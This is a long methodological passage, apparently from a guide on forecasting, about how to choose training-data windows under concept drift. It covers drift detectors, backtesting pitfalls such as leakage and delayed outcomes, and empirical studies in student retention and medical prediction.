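In machine learning, the same problem arises with data streams, where new records arrive continuously. A drift detector monitors the stream and signals when something seems to have changed. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) review fifteen of these detectors in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. In the general scheme, the model predicts each new case and then receives the true outcome, and the detector updates a measure of performance. When the measure crosses a threshold, the model retrains on a buffer of recent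 cases and discards older ones.

Many detectors track the model's error rate. One common rule gives a warning when the error rate rises two standard deviations above its lowest level so far, and declares drift at three. ADWIN, a widely used detector, keeps a window of recent errors and splits it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift if the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

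A model's error rate can rise without concept drift. Suppose a model predicts that every student will return, but only 80% of students with high grades and 50% of the others actually do. If the share of students with high grades falls from 60% to 40%, the error rate rises from 32% to 38%, although the relation between grades and returning has not changed. Other detectors compare only the inputs, so they don't need outcomes, but they can miss concept drift completely and raise alarms over harmless changes in the mix of cases.

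Retraining only on the latest cases after an alarm is also a crude response. It makes sense after a large break, but very few new cases are available at that point, so the variance is at its highest. Retraining can therefore make predictions worse even when the relation has drifted.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that the problem as usually stated has no definite answer. A detector must compare one stretch of data with another, and the result depends on where the stretches begin and end. In their example, the mean of a variable rises steadily from 0 to 10. If the detector splits the data in the middle, it compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, neither of which matches the mean at the start or the end. Moving the split later brings the newer average closer to the present mean, but the older average then covers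 nearly all the earlier data.

When an old relation returns, the result depends even more clearly on which years are compared. Suppose a college's return rate was 70% in 2010–2013, 60% in 2014–2017 and 70% again in 2018–2021. Comparing the last four years with the four before them shows a rise of ten points. Comparing the last six years with the first six shows no change, since both average 66.7%.

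Their other argument is that nobody can check the alarms. Real data do not record when the relation changed, so researchers test detectors largely on artificial data. Khan and Sadaoui use six artificial streams with three drifts each and two real ones in which the number of drifts is unknown. Better predictions after an alarm do not prove that the alarm was correct either. Detectors that raise alarms more often tend to give better results, up to a point, and Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest that this is because the model retrains more often on fresh data. If so, the gain would come from moving the end of the training window forward, even if there had been no drift.

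They also ran 22 methods on eleven real or partly real streams, with between 1,600 and 581,012 cases. Two simple models, each paired with five versions of drift detectors, had median ranks between 9 and 16. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a median rank of 3 when it was retrained at intervals on all past data. An adaptive forest with built-in detectors did slightly better, at 2, but it could update after every case. When it could update only as often as the ordinary forests, it did not come first on any stream. The forest trained on all past data was then the most accurate on eight streams, and a forest trained only on the latest batch was the most accurate on the other three.

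The comparison somewhat favors the full history, since on most streams the latest batch was only 50 cases. On one stream with 426 inputs, the full history won by 79.0% to 62.9%, but a window of a few hundred cases might have done much better than one of 50. The wins for the forest trained only on the latest batch are stronger evidence. It won on the electricity prices, with 50 cases, and on both streams of insect data, with 500. On one of the insect streams, where the drift was abrupt, its accuracy was 69.8%, against 63.2% for the full history.

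"Ill-posed" is too strong for the structural break tests. If the relation changed once and was stable before and after, the break has a definite date and size, which a forecaster can estimate. The criticism applies more strongly to a general-purpose detector that has to give a yes or no without any such assumption. Gower-Winter and colleagues, who do not call detection pointless, want researchers to study where and how a relation changes, which would help a forecaster decide which old data are still useful.

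### When a test finds nothing

If a test does not reject the hypothesis of no change, or a drift detector signals no change, there may have been no drift, the drift may have been too small to matter, or there may be too few data to tell. To distinguish these cases, a forecaster needs the estimated change and its margin of error as well as the result.

Take two colleges that both suspect a change three years ago and have twelve years of records. One admits 20 students with high grades a year and the other 2,000. With a noise variance of 0.21, the standard error of the estimated change in the return rate is 6.8 percentage points at the small college and 0.68 at the large one. Suppose the small college estimates a fall of 4 points and the large one a fall of 0.4. Neither result is significant, but the 95% confidence intervals are very different:

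| | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students a year | −4 points | −17.4 to +9.4 |
| 2,000 students a year | −0.4 points | −1.7 to +0.9 |

At the large college, any change is probably too small to matter. Even if the rate fell by 1.7 points, using the full history would overstate it by only about 1.3 points. At the small college, by the same reasoning, the error could be 13 points, so the result is no evidence that the old data are safe to use.

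The small college could easily miss a change that matters. If its true return rate fell by ten points, as in the earlier calculation, training on the last three years would nearly halve the excess error. But the ordinary test would detect the fall in only about 31% of samples, and Boot and Pick's test for a change at a known date would detect it in about 12%.

Neither college can show that there was no drift at all, because an interval around zero always includes small changes. This matters little for choosing a window, since the full history is the right choice whether the change is zero or negligible. It is harder to show that the full history is the better of the two windows. If the date of the break is known, the two windows predict equally well when the break is one standard error in size, but the interval extends almost two standard errors either side of the estimate. It therefore always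 includes some breaks for which the recent data would predict better. A large sample can still show that the forecaster loses little accuracy by using the full history.

The choice of test also affects how much a null result means. According to the Stata manual, tests based on the largest statistic, such as the sup-Wald, have much less power than tests that average over all candidate dates, and averaging works best when the change is small. Stock and Watson had a similar problem with a test for coefficients that follow a random walk. It rejected stability for 20% of their single series at the 5% level, but after a correction for uneven noise it rejected no more often than expected by chance. They did not take this as evidence of stability, because the correction probably also reduced the test's power to detect real drift.

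A college with too few students to detect a change in the relation may be able to use other colleges' records as well. If a dozen similar colleges came under the same new aid rule in the same year, their pooled records could show whether the relation changed, and roughly by how much, long before any one college's records could.

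## Comparing windows on past forecasts

A forecaster who can't tell whether the relation has changed can still check which training window would have predicted best in the past, usually with a backtest. The forecaster goes back to several past dates, trains a model on each candidate window using only the data available then, and compares the forecasts with what happened.

### Running a backtest

1. List the candidate windows. For the college these might be the last three classes, the last five and the full history. If it suspects a change at a particular date, such as a new aid rule in 2014, it can add a window that starts there.
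2. Choose several past forecast dates.
3. At each date, fit the model to each window, using only what the college knew on that date.
4. Forecast the next period with every model.
5. Score all the models on the same cases, and record the difference between windows for each test period.

As explained earlier, the latest outcomes the college knows in August 2022 are those of the 2020 class. With the same two-year lag at each past date, it could run this backtest:

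| Forecast made in August | Three-year window | Full history | Test class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2012–2014 | 2010–2014 | 2016 |
| 2017 | 2013–2015 | 2010–2015 | 2017 |
| 2018 | 2014–2016 | 2010–2016 | 2018 |
| 2019 | 2015–2017 | 2010–2017 | 2019 |
| 2020 | 2016–2018 | 2010–2018 | 2020 |

The backtest compares training on three classes with training on five to nine, but the choice in 2022 is between three and eleven. Dropping the earliest test years would bring the comparison closer to that choice but leave fewer results to average.

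The rule in step 3 is easy to break by accident. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leaks of future information, warns that they can come from preparing the data as well as from outcomes. If the college rescales grades using the average of all twelve classes, its "2016" forecast depends on the grades of students who entered in 2021.

A leak can also favor one method over another. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) audits a public ranking of methods for predicting changes in networks. The models could use past outcomes before they should have been available. On one dataset, this gave a method that aggregates links near-perfect scores, while a neural network's score rose by only about 0.006. Leaked outcomes from the latest year would probably help a short training window more than a long one, because that year makes up a larger share of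 the short window's data.

Step 5 uses the same test cases for every window because some years and some people are harder to predict than others. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, ranked three models of daily air pollution at 425 European monitoring stations. They then moved the monthly refitting dates by fifteen days, ranked the models again, and measured the difference between the rankings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (reversed). The average difference was 0.721 when the move also changed which days they scored, and 0.230 when they scored the same days both times. If one window can't produce a forecast for some date, the forecaster should therefore drop that date for every window and report doing so, as *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends.

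The length of the test period depends on how long the model will stay in use. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) tested each model on every later period in the data, because hospitals often use a risk score for years without updating it. A college that refits its model every summer needs to test only on the next class.

After choosing a window length, the forecaster should refit the model on the latest data. If a window of three classes did best, the model for 2022 should use the classes of 2018–2020. *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought*, an essay on splitting data by time, distinguishes a model's settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, from the coefficients or rules it learns. The forecaster can keep the settings that did well in testing but should re-estimate the coefficients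 or rules.

### Separating recency from quantity

The cases in a short window are more recent than those in the full history, but also fewer. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues trained a third model on a random sample of the full history with as many cases as the short window. A difference between this model and the short-window model therefore comes from the age of the data, while a difference between it and the full-history model comes from the number of cases, since both were trained on data from the same years.

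The table applies this control to the earlier example, in which the return rate among students with high grades fell from 80% to 70% three years ago. It gives the excess error for a random sample with the same mix of years as the full history, alongside those for the two windows.

| Students a year | Last three years | Random sample of the same size | All twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0035 | 0.0091 | 0.0065 |
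| 5 | 0.0140 | 0.0196 | 0.0091 |

In both rows, the random sample's error is 0.0056 higher than the short window's because three quarters of its cases are outdated. If the smaller college compared only the two windows, it would find that the full history had the lower error and might conclude that nothing had changed. The random sample would show that the old data were causing bias and that the extra cases more than made up for it. The college might do better still by keeping the old cases but giving them less weight.

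One random sample can be unrepresentative, so the forecaster should average the results of several. A difference due to the age of the data can also have causes other than concept drift. Recent students may resemble the next class more closely, or the college may have started recording something useful only recently. In the cancer registries that Zhou and colleagues studied, one coding scheme for the extent of the disease came into use by 1988 and disappeared in 2003.

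### Tuning and the latest data

Most machine-learning models have settings to tune, and the best values depend on the amount of data. A model trained on few cases usually has to be simpler. A forecaster who tunes the settings on the full history and reuses them for a three-year window puts the short window at a disadvantage, and may take the result as evidence for keeping old data. Tuning the model separately and equally thoroughly for each window avoids this. In their comparisons of data splits, Cai and Ye gave most methods 100 tuning trials and then averaged the results of 15 training runs.

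Tuning requires validation cases, and forecasters commonly set aside the newest ones. Setting aside the latest year removes a third of the data from a three-year window but only a ninth from a nine-year history, and neither model then trains on that year. For many models, the forecaster can solve both problems by refitting on the whole window once the settings are fixed. Neural networks are harder to refit this way because forecasters typically use the validation cases to decide when to stop training.

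In the experiment described earlier, Cai and Ye removed the resulting training lag, which improved results by an average of 1.62% across three neural-network methods and eight datasets. They trained on the same number of cases with and without the lag, so the gain did not come from extra data. The gain was largest, at 2.19%, for a method that predicts from the most similar training cases.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from two datasets. The error fell by about 10% on Russian house prices, and the AUROC rose by about 3% on shoppers' responses to special offers. The average gain over the other six datasets was only about 0.03%, and all three methods did slightly worse on weather data. In the two datasets with large gains, the cases were spread very unevenly over time. Because Cai and Ye matched the number of cases rather than the length of time, the lag they removed varied in length.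 Training on the latest data can help a lot, but a forecaster shouldn't expect a gain of 1.62% on any particular problem.

Cai and Ye recommend training on the newest cases and validating on older ones, though drawing the validation cases at random worked about as well on average. They used the random cases only to select a model, and measured its accuracy on later data. Their result is therefore compatible with *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021), which found that random splits leak information into the training data when predicting failures of computing jobs and hard disks. Lyu and colleagues were concerned with how accurate a model appears to be, rather than with which model to select.

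### Outcomes that take years to arrive

The college learns within about a year whether a student has returned, but many forecasters wait much longer for outcomes. *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)* (Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker, 2024) discusses American schools that predict in ninth grade who will graduate. Graduation comes at the end of the fourth year, so a school making predictions for the ninth-graders of 2019 can train on the ninth-graders of 2015 at the latest. A backtest that trains on the ninth-graders of 2018 and tests on those of 2019 keeps the years in order but uses outcomes that nobody knew in 2019.

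They solve this by requiring the test class to start ninth grade only after the outcomes of the training classes are known. This takes eight years of data for a prediction made in ninth grade, and 24 for one made in first grade.

A backtest without this gap can favor short windows. Suppose the relation changed with the 2016 class. In a test on the 2019 class, a three-year window without a gap would cover the classes of 2016–2018, all from after the change, and would probably do very well. In real use, the window would have covered 2013–2015, and neither it nor the full history would have included any students from after the change.

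The gap does not always change the measured accuracy much. Using data on about 740,000 students in 76 school districts, Esbenshade and colleagues found that simpler tests usually gave results reasonably close to the strict test's. But when they trained separate models for four of the districts, one model lost accuracy rapidly. They note that places with too little data for the strict test are also the most likely to need it.

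A forecaster may want to include recent cohorts before all their outcomes are known, counting every case without the outcome so far as a negative. These early negatives can look just like drift. Suppose 10% of the loans made each year default within seven years, and a quarter of those defaults happen in the first two years. Loans made two years ago will then show a default rate of 2.5%, although their seven-year rate will still be 10%.

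Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, prove that this misleads ADWIN and other methods that adjust the window automatically. With enough data, these methods correctly detect that the youngest group differs from the others and discard everything else, leaving only the group with the least complete outcomes. Collecting more data makes this more certain. A backtest can go wrong in a similar way if its test cases also have incomplete outcomes, because the window that most understates the final rate may then score best.

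Solutions include waiting until the outcomes are final and correcting for the missing ones. Yin and colleagues compared the two on US mortgages. At the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, they trained models to predict what share of the loans made in each of the six latest years would default within seven years. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true default rate.

| Outcomes used for training | 2006–2012 | 2013–2018 |
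|---|---|---|
| Defaults so far | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans old enough to have final outcomes | 78% | 116% |
| Defaults so far, corrected for the loans' age | 49% | 26% |
| Final outcomes for all loans (not available in practice) | 3% | 3% |

Waiting gave the worst predictions of the default rate. The training data lagged far behind while default rates changed tenfold, and in the later years it still included loans from the housing crisis. The correction uses older loans to estimate what share of defaults has normally occurred by a given age. In the example above, dividing 2.5% by a quarter gives the correct rate of 10%. This works only if defaults occur at the usual pace, and it helped less during the crisis. In a backtest, the forecaster should estimate the correction at each forecast date from the data available then, and test only on groups whose outcomes are now final.

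### Reading the results

Suppose the college runs its backtest and subtracts the AUROC of the full history from that of the three-year window. The figures are invented:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.004 | 0.006 | 0.001 | −0.003 | 0.002 |

The five differences have a standard deviation of about 0.006, which gives a standard error of about 0.003 (0.006/√5), larger than the average difference of 0.002. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.009, so the backtest does not show which window is better. If the differences kept varying this much, the college would need about 35 test years before an average of 0.002 was two standard errors from zero. This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats the years as independent, although the training data for successive years overlap.

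The college would have chosen the short window if it had tested only on the 2016 class, and the full history if it had tested only on the 2017 class. Other details of the test can also change the result of a close comparison. Monahan and da Silva scored their three pollution models on the same days under two procedures, fitting them once and refitting them every month. The best model differed between the procedures at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones, and the rankings changed most where the models were close in accuracy.

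A comparison with many forecast dates can detect much smaller differences. In *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts*, Bulut (2026) used five pretrained models to predict the next-day returns of 56 financial assets on 434 dates, once from the last 64 daily returns and once from the last 256. The shorter history increased the average error of all five models by about 1% to 3%.

These 24,304 pairs of forecasts are not independent, since assets tend to move together and conditions persist from day to day. Bulut therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling blocks of 20 consecutive dates, keeping all the assets and both histories together, and also corrected for testing five models. The difference remained significant for every model. But always predicting a return of zero gave a lower error than any of the models with either history, so the better of two windows may still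 have no practical use.

If a short window clearly wins with fewer cases, drift is the likely cause, because extra cases from an unchanged relation would normally help. If it ties or loses, there may have been no drift, or the benefit of extra cases may have outweighed the harm from drift. Bulut's real-data comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the shorter history also gave the models less data. In a separate simulation, Bulut kept the recent returns identical and changed only the older ones to follow the opposite pattern. With the stronger of two signals, this change made all five models less likely to beat a forecast of zero. Old data can therefore mislead a model even when shortening the history does not help on real data. A backtest can check for this by using the random sample described above, cut to the size of the short window.

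The college should also record a measure of calibration for each window, because the AUROC can miss some errors. Esbenshade and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason they saw no clear fall in AUROC during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Trying many windows

The more windows a forecaster compares, the more likely one of them is to do well by luck. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) examined this problem in tests of whether one model forecasts better than another. They simulated series of 200 periods in which neither model had a real advantage, so a test at the 5% level should have found one in about 5% of samples. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 periods and kept the most favorable result, the tests found an advantage in 17.5% to 25.3% of samples. With only five windows, the tests still found one in more than 13%.

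The winning window's score is also too high. Suppose ten windows are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent chance error of about 0.003. The highest-scoring window will then appear about 0.005 better than it is, on average. Real windows overlap, so their errors are similar, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

To get a fair score, the forecaster can choose the window using the earlier test years and report its accuracy on later years that weren't used to choose it. The same applies when a program chooses the window by cross-validation. The college has only five test years, so it can't set many aside for this. It can instead pick two or three candidate windows before looking at any results, and then report the scores of all of them.

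Choosing a single window in advance is also risky. Rossi and Inoue found that when the relation changes partway through the sample, a test based on one arbitrary window can easily miss a real advantage. They propose computing the test statistic for a wide range of windows and comparing the largest value with a stricter threshold, such as 2.75 instead of 1.96 for one common test. When they applied tests of this kind to exchange rates, they found stronger evidence that economic models could beat a forecast of no change than with the usual 120-month window, and the evidence tended to appear in shorter windows. Testing many windows makes the conclusion about the models more reliable, but it does not identify the best window, which was not the aim of their work.

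## What comparisons found in health and education

Several studies in health and education have trained the same kind of model on different periods of past data and compared how well each version predicted later cases. The findings differ even between colleges in one state and between datasets on the same disease.

### Student retention at 23 colleges

Before turning to real students, Yao and colleagues simulated 50 periods with 5,000 people in each. A logistic regression with 19 inputs predicted outcomes in the last period, and they extended its training window further and further back. They ran this experiment in four versions:

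| What changed over the 50 periods | Effect of a longer window on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Small gain at first, then flat |
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | No clear effect |
| The relation (concept drift) | Stable at first, then a steady decline |
| Both | A decline, but a milder one than with concept drift alone |

More data soon stopped helping because a single period already supplied about 250 cases for each coefficient, which kept the variance small. In the versions with concept drift, every coefficient changed in a straight line over the series. A model trained on the latest five periods therefore lagged by only about 6% of the total change, while one trained on all 49 earlier periods learned roughly the relation from the middle of the series.

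Covariate shift did no harm in this simulation, but the test was easy because the model had the same mathematical form as the process that produced the data. Real models only approximate that process. Suppose the chance of returning rises steeply with grades among weak students and hardly at all among strong ones. A model that assumes a constant slope will fit a steep one to a class of mostly weak students, and that slope will be wrong for a later class with better grades, even if the relation between grades and returning has not changed.

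For the real students, Yao and colleagues used the same set of inputs at every college. They show three colleges in detail, one for each pattern described earlier: as the history grows longer, AUROC stays flat, rises slowly but steadily, or rises and then falls. The other twenty colleges each followed one of these patterns.

The colleges differed in how long older classes kept helping, even though all 23 belong to one state system and were predicting the same outcome from the same inputs, so a college can't safely copy its window from another. The average college had about 4,700 new students a year, close to the simulation's 5,000 per period, yet at some colleges the gain from older classes lasted much longer than in the simulation. Some of these colleges may be well below average in size, or the real relation may be more complicated and so need more data.

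Each college's curve depends on a single test class, so a modest rise or fall may be partly due to chance. The 2021 entrants also started during the Covid-19 pandemic, when data from classes before 2020 may have been less useful for prediction than usual.

### Does measured drift explain the losses?

Yao and colleagues also examined whether concept drift caused the declines. They could calculate the drift directly in the simulation, where they knew the true coefficients, but had to estimate it for the real colleges. They avoided drift detectors based on a model's errors, because those would have used a model's performance to explain that same performance.

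Their drift score compares students with similar students:

1. Condense the inputs into a smaller number of combined variables.
2. For each student, estimate the chance of returning as the return rate among the most similar students. Do this separately in the training data and in the 2021 class.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of estimates are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
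4. Predict this score from a measure of covariate shift, and keep only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained.

The last step corrects for changes in the mix of students, which also change who counts as similar and can raise the drift score even when the relation is stable. But if the student body and the relation changed over the same years, it will also remove some of the real drift. At the three colleges shown in detail, covariate shift and the drift score both tended to rise as the window reached further back. Yao and colleagues add that the method can work less well when there are many inputs or few students of some kinds.

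They then pooled all the colleges and window lengths and regressed AUROC on concept drift, covariate shift and their product, with a separate baseline for each college. Neither kind of change had a significant effect. This could mean that drift was absent, harmless or hidden by noise.

They suspected noise, so they split the training sets into thirds by size and repeated the regression in each. The estimated effect of drift became more negative as the training sets grew. In the largest third it was −0.54 (p = 0.003), so a drift score 0.01 higher went with an AUROC about 0.005 lower, before allowing for any interaction with covariate shift.

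The bias and variance calculation would predict this pattern, because bias from outdated classes is easier to see when a large training set leaves little variance.

However, the split came after the pooled regression had found nothing, and testing several subgroups makes a significant result more likely to appear by chance. The largest training sets also tend to come from large colleges and long windows, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. The regression also doesn't show where a college should start its window, and Yao and colleagues say they cannot yet identify when more history stops being useful.

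They also found that, in the larger training sets, the coefficient on the product of concept drift and covariate shift was positive and significant. In a regression on AUROC, this would normally mean that concept drift does less harm when the mix of students has also changed, but they interpret it as the two kinds of change compounding the damage. The usual reading would also fit their simulation, where the decline was milder when both changed, although the interaction there was not significant.

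### When groups drift at different speeds

In another simulation, Yao and colleagues fitted a single model to two groups, one in which the relation drifted and one in which it stayed the same. As the training window grew, the AUROC fell for the drifting group and slowly rose for the stable one. Adding older data pulled the shared coefficients towards the earlier relation, which still held only for the stable group. When only the mix of inputs changed in one group, the gap between the groups stayed the same as the window grew.

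They also simulated two attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, with drift in one group of each. For people in both drifting groups, the combined effect was not simply the sum of the separate effects. Drift in the same direction could narrow the accuracy gap, and drift in opposite directions could widen it.

The analysis of the real colleges divided students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority. The smallest group, minority men, made up 12.9% of students, and the largest, non-minority women, made up 37.5%. Larger differences in drift between the groups went with larger differences in AUROC (coefficient 0.56, p = 0.002). An extra 0.01 difference in drift went with an extra difference of nearly 0.006 in AUROC. Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect (p = 0.916). No group was worst off at every college.

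Small groups may account for part of this association. Both measures take the difference between the highest and lowest group, and chance error tends to widen such differences, especially when a group has few students. The separate baseline for each college reduces this problem by comparing windows within a college, but may not eliminate it.

A college that chooses its training window by overall AUROC could miss a loss of accuracy in a minority group. If the relation is stable for most students but changing for a smaller group, a longer history may raise the overall AUROC while making predictions for that group worse. Recording each group's AUROC for every window would reveal this, although a small group may need several test years before the differences can be distinguished from chance.

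### The role of sample size in medical data

*Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) used medical records to compare training on a sliding window of the latest four periods with training on the full history. The periods were months for Covid-19 and years for other conditions, and the window had four of them so that it would include enough cases with the rarer outcome. The table below gives results from the longer 2023 version, which added chest X-rays. The X-ray model is a neural network, and the others are logistic regressions. The last column refers to a random sample of the full history, the same size as the window, which separates the effect of the data's age from the effect of their quantity.

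| Data | Cases | Sliding window compared with full history | Equal-size sample of full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths, national | 941,140 | Better at every model age | About as good as full history |
| Covid-19 deaths, regional | 35,293 | Worse | Also worse than full history |
| Colon cancer survival | 254,112 | Little difference | Little difference |
| Breast cancer survival | 462,023 | Similar at first, clearly worse after 8 to 22 years | Better than the window after 8 to 22 years |
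| Lung cancer survival | 457,695 | Similar at first, clearly worse after 8 to 22 years | Better than the window after 8 to 22 years |
| Intensive care deaths | 53,050 | Worse in later years | Also worse than full history |
| Deaths on the liver transplant list | 143,709 | Worse in later years | Also worse than full history |
| Chest X-ray findings | 376,204 | Worse in later years | Also worse than full history |

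The two Covid-19 datasets cover nearly the same months, from March 2020 to early 2022, so treatments, variants and vaccination were changing during both. The national data averaged about 35,000 hospital patients a month, so a four-month window held about 140,000 patients and 28,000 deaths. The model had relatively few inputs, so more cases would have improved it little. Reducing the full history to the same number of patients as the window hardly affected accuracy, so training on only the most recent months lost almost nothing from the smaller sample.

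The regional data came from one healthcare provider in Pennsylvania and averaged about 1,500 patients a month. Four months of data contained about 250 deaths, and half of those were used to train a model with well over a hundred inputs. The sliding window and the equal-size sample did about equally badly, so newer data gave no visible advantage at that size. The extra cases in the full history did help.

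Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, because they cover different patients. The national data cover patients already in hospital, of whom 20% died. The regional data cover everyone who tested positive with the provider and was not yet in intensive care, of whom 4% died within 90 days. Drift may have mattered more for one prediction than the other. Even so, the equal-size samples show that the amount of data limited the predictions in the regional data but not in the national data.

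The intensive care, liver and X-ray data showed the least harmful drift in this group. Accuracy stayed fairly stable over the years, and Zhou and colleagues found that most of the important inputs in the intensive care data were stable too. In all three datasets, the sliding window and the equal-size sample performed similarly in later years, and the full history performed better than both. An older case was about as useful as a recent one, so discarding older data only made the sample smaller.

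Training on the recent window matched or slightly beat training on the full history for patients from the last year of the training data. In real use, though, a forecaster would not encounter those patients.

The intensive care and X-ray data may have been less stable than they appeared, because the records give each patient's date only as a three-year range to protect privacy. Zhou and colleagues used the middle year, which mixes neighboring years together and could hide a short-lived change. The liver data come with no such warning and gave the same result.

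### When the recorded inputs change

The breast and lung cancer results have a different cause, likely a change in how American cancer registries recorded the extent of the disease. Sample size can't explain why the four-year window did worse, because the window held tens of thousands of patients and the equal-size sample still did better.

For lung cancer, the registries used one code from 1983 to 1987, a more detailed one from 1988 to 2003, and another system from 2004. The AUROC of newly trained models jumped when the first code appeared in 1983 and again when the detailed one appeared in 1988. Several models that relied on the detailed code lost much of their accuracy when the registries replaced it in 2004.

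A model trained on cases from 1990–1993 learns to depend on the detailed code, because nearly all those cases have it. When the code is missing for patients diagnosed in 2005, the model has little basis for predicting their survival from other inputs. A model trained on 1975–1993 has also learned from thirteen years of patients without the code, using inputs such as the type of tumor to predict their survival. The older cases are useful here because they lack the code, as the 2005 cases do, but nobody could have known in 1993 that it would be missing later.

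For colon cancer, the choice of training window made little difference, even though AUROC also jumped around 1988 and 2003. A change in coding therefore doesn't always make the full history the better choice.

The advantage of long histories in these registries also depends on keeping a model in use for many years. A registry that refitted its model every year would soon have cases with the new codes, so it would face the problem mainly just after a change. It could also prepare for an announced change by training a second model without the inputs due to disappear.

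Hospitals face similar changes when they replace their record systems. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Nestor and colleagues (2019), who predicted deaths in intensive care from 2003 to 2012 at a hospital that changed systems in 2008. They compared training on 2001–2002, on the previous year and on the full history. Accuracy dropped sharply with the change, but they avoided most of the drop by training on the full history and combining raw measurements into clinical concepts that meant the same in both systems. Because they combined these two steps, the result doesn't show how much the older data helped on their own.

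A model trained only on current data may also predict poorly when the relation next changes. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) used simulated clinical data to compare such a model with methods that also use historical periods. The current-only model predicted poorly after a later shift. The paper's own method, which also uses historical data, had the highest AUROC in the worst future period.

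Maximin, a method that uses old data cautiously by guarding against the worst case, scored low in every setting, so caution alone was not enough. Training on data from before the shift and testing on data from after it gave the largest losses overall, and these grew with the size of the shift. The researchers created both the data and the winning method, so the result shows that older data can help after a shift, but not how often it does in real hospitals.

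### Testing old data on their own

Another way to study drift is to train on one old period at a time. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, using 107,653 intensive care admissions at 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong between April 2008 and March 2019. They trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on 2018. The table gives the results for the years they highlight.

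| Training year | AUROC for death | Average error for length of stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.8516 | 2.7186 |
| 2013 | 0.8809 | – |
| 2016 | – | 2.6186 |
| 2017 | 0.8783 | 2.6188 |

Models trained on older data predicted less well. Training on data from 2008 instead of 2017 lowered the AUROC by 0.027 and raised the average error in predicted length of stay by 0.1 days, or about 4%. This error fell steadily as the training data became more recent.

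For predicting deaths, the best training year was 2013, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an unusually good match between that year's patients and those of 2018. Chance alone may explain the result. With an average of about 9,800 admissions a year, the standard error of one AUROC near 0.88 is a little over 0.005. The models trained on 2013 and 2017 data differ by only 0.0026. Testing them on the same patients makes the comparison more precise than that standard error suggests, but 2013 was also the best of ten years, and the highest of ten scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

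The study shows that data from 2008 are a worse substitute for data from 2017, but it does not show whether adding the 2008 data to the 2017 data would do harm. Data that predict poorly alone can still improve a model that also has recent cases. In the earlier example with 30 old cases, 10 new ones and a break of 0.3, the excess error is 0.123 with only the old cases and 0.100 with only the new ones, but 0.076 with all 40.

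The Hong Kong data offer weak evidence of this. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same type of model on a random four fifths of the data from all eleven years and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was 0.907, higher than any single year gave. But the test data came from the same years as the training data, which made the test easier and may explain part of the gain.

Over shorter periods, the age of the data may make almost no difference. Jiao and Kannampallil (2024), in *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, predicted how long operations would last at four hospitals around St. Louis. They trained two neural networks with the same settings, one on 27,028 cases from October 2022 to January 2023 and the other on 25,586 cases from May to July 2023. Both then made predictions every minute during operations from August to November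 2023.

The comparison used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the average absolute error to forecasts that give a range of probabilities. The older model scored 27.62 minutes and the newer one 27.41, so the gain from newer data was about 13 seconds, too small to matter to a hospital. The published standard errors, 0.024 minutes for each model, are probably too small for judging this difference, because each operation contributed about a hundred predictions that are far from independent.

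The older model also showed no measurable decline over ten months of use, which included the yearly turnover of trainee doctors. Jiao and Kannampallil suggest that the signs that an operation is ending, such as the patient starting to breathe unaided or receiving a drug that reverses muscle relaxants, are likely to stay the same over time. They think retraining once a year would probably be enough.

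This is good evidence against harmful drift within that year, because the two training sets were nearly equal in size and the researchers tested both models on the same later operations. It suggests that a hospital retraining its model in August 2023 should have used the older and newer cases together, which would have roughly doubled the data. The study did not test this combination, and it can't show whether cases from five or ten years earlier would have been as useful.

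### Short windows chosen for other reasons

Some medical studies use a sliding window for reasons other than accuracy. *Dynamic prediction of hospital admission with medical claim data* describes a model that predicts admissions from only several recent windows of monthly insurance claims. The stated benefit is lower use of memory and computing power. These savings can justify a short window if accuracy hardly drops, but they are not evidence that older claims would make the predictions less accurate.

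*Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* (de Oliveira, Leal and colleagues, 2026) studied transplants in the state of São Paulo. It trained on four consecutive years and tested on the next, moving forward a year at a time, to imitate clinical use, in which a model trained on past patients predicts the survival of new ones. Training on the full history would imitate clinical use equally well, since a hospital in 2022 would also have had the records from 2007 onwards.

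The choice of training period could matter here because the dataset is small. The study covers 7,098 transplants over 16 years, or about 440 a year, and began with 77 attributes for each. Training on 2018–2021 provides roughly 1,800 transplants, while the full history up to 2021 would provide more than 6,000. In the final test, on transplants from 2022, the best model had an AUROC of only 0.599. This may be because survival after a transplant is hard to predict from these records, but too little training data could also have contributed.

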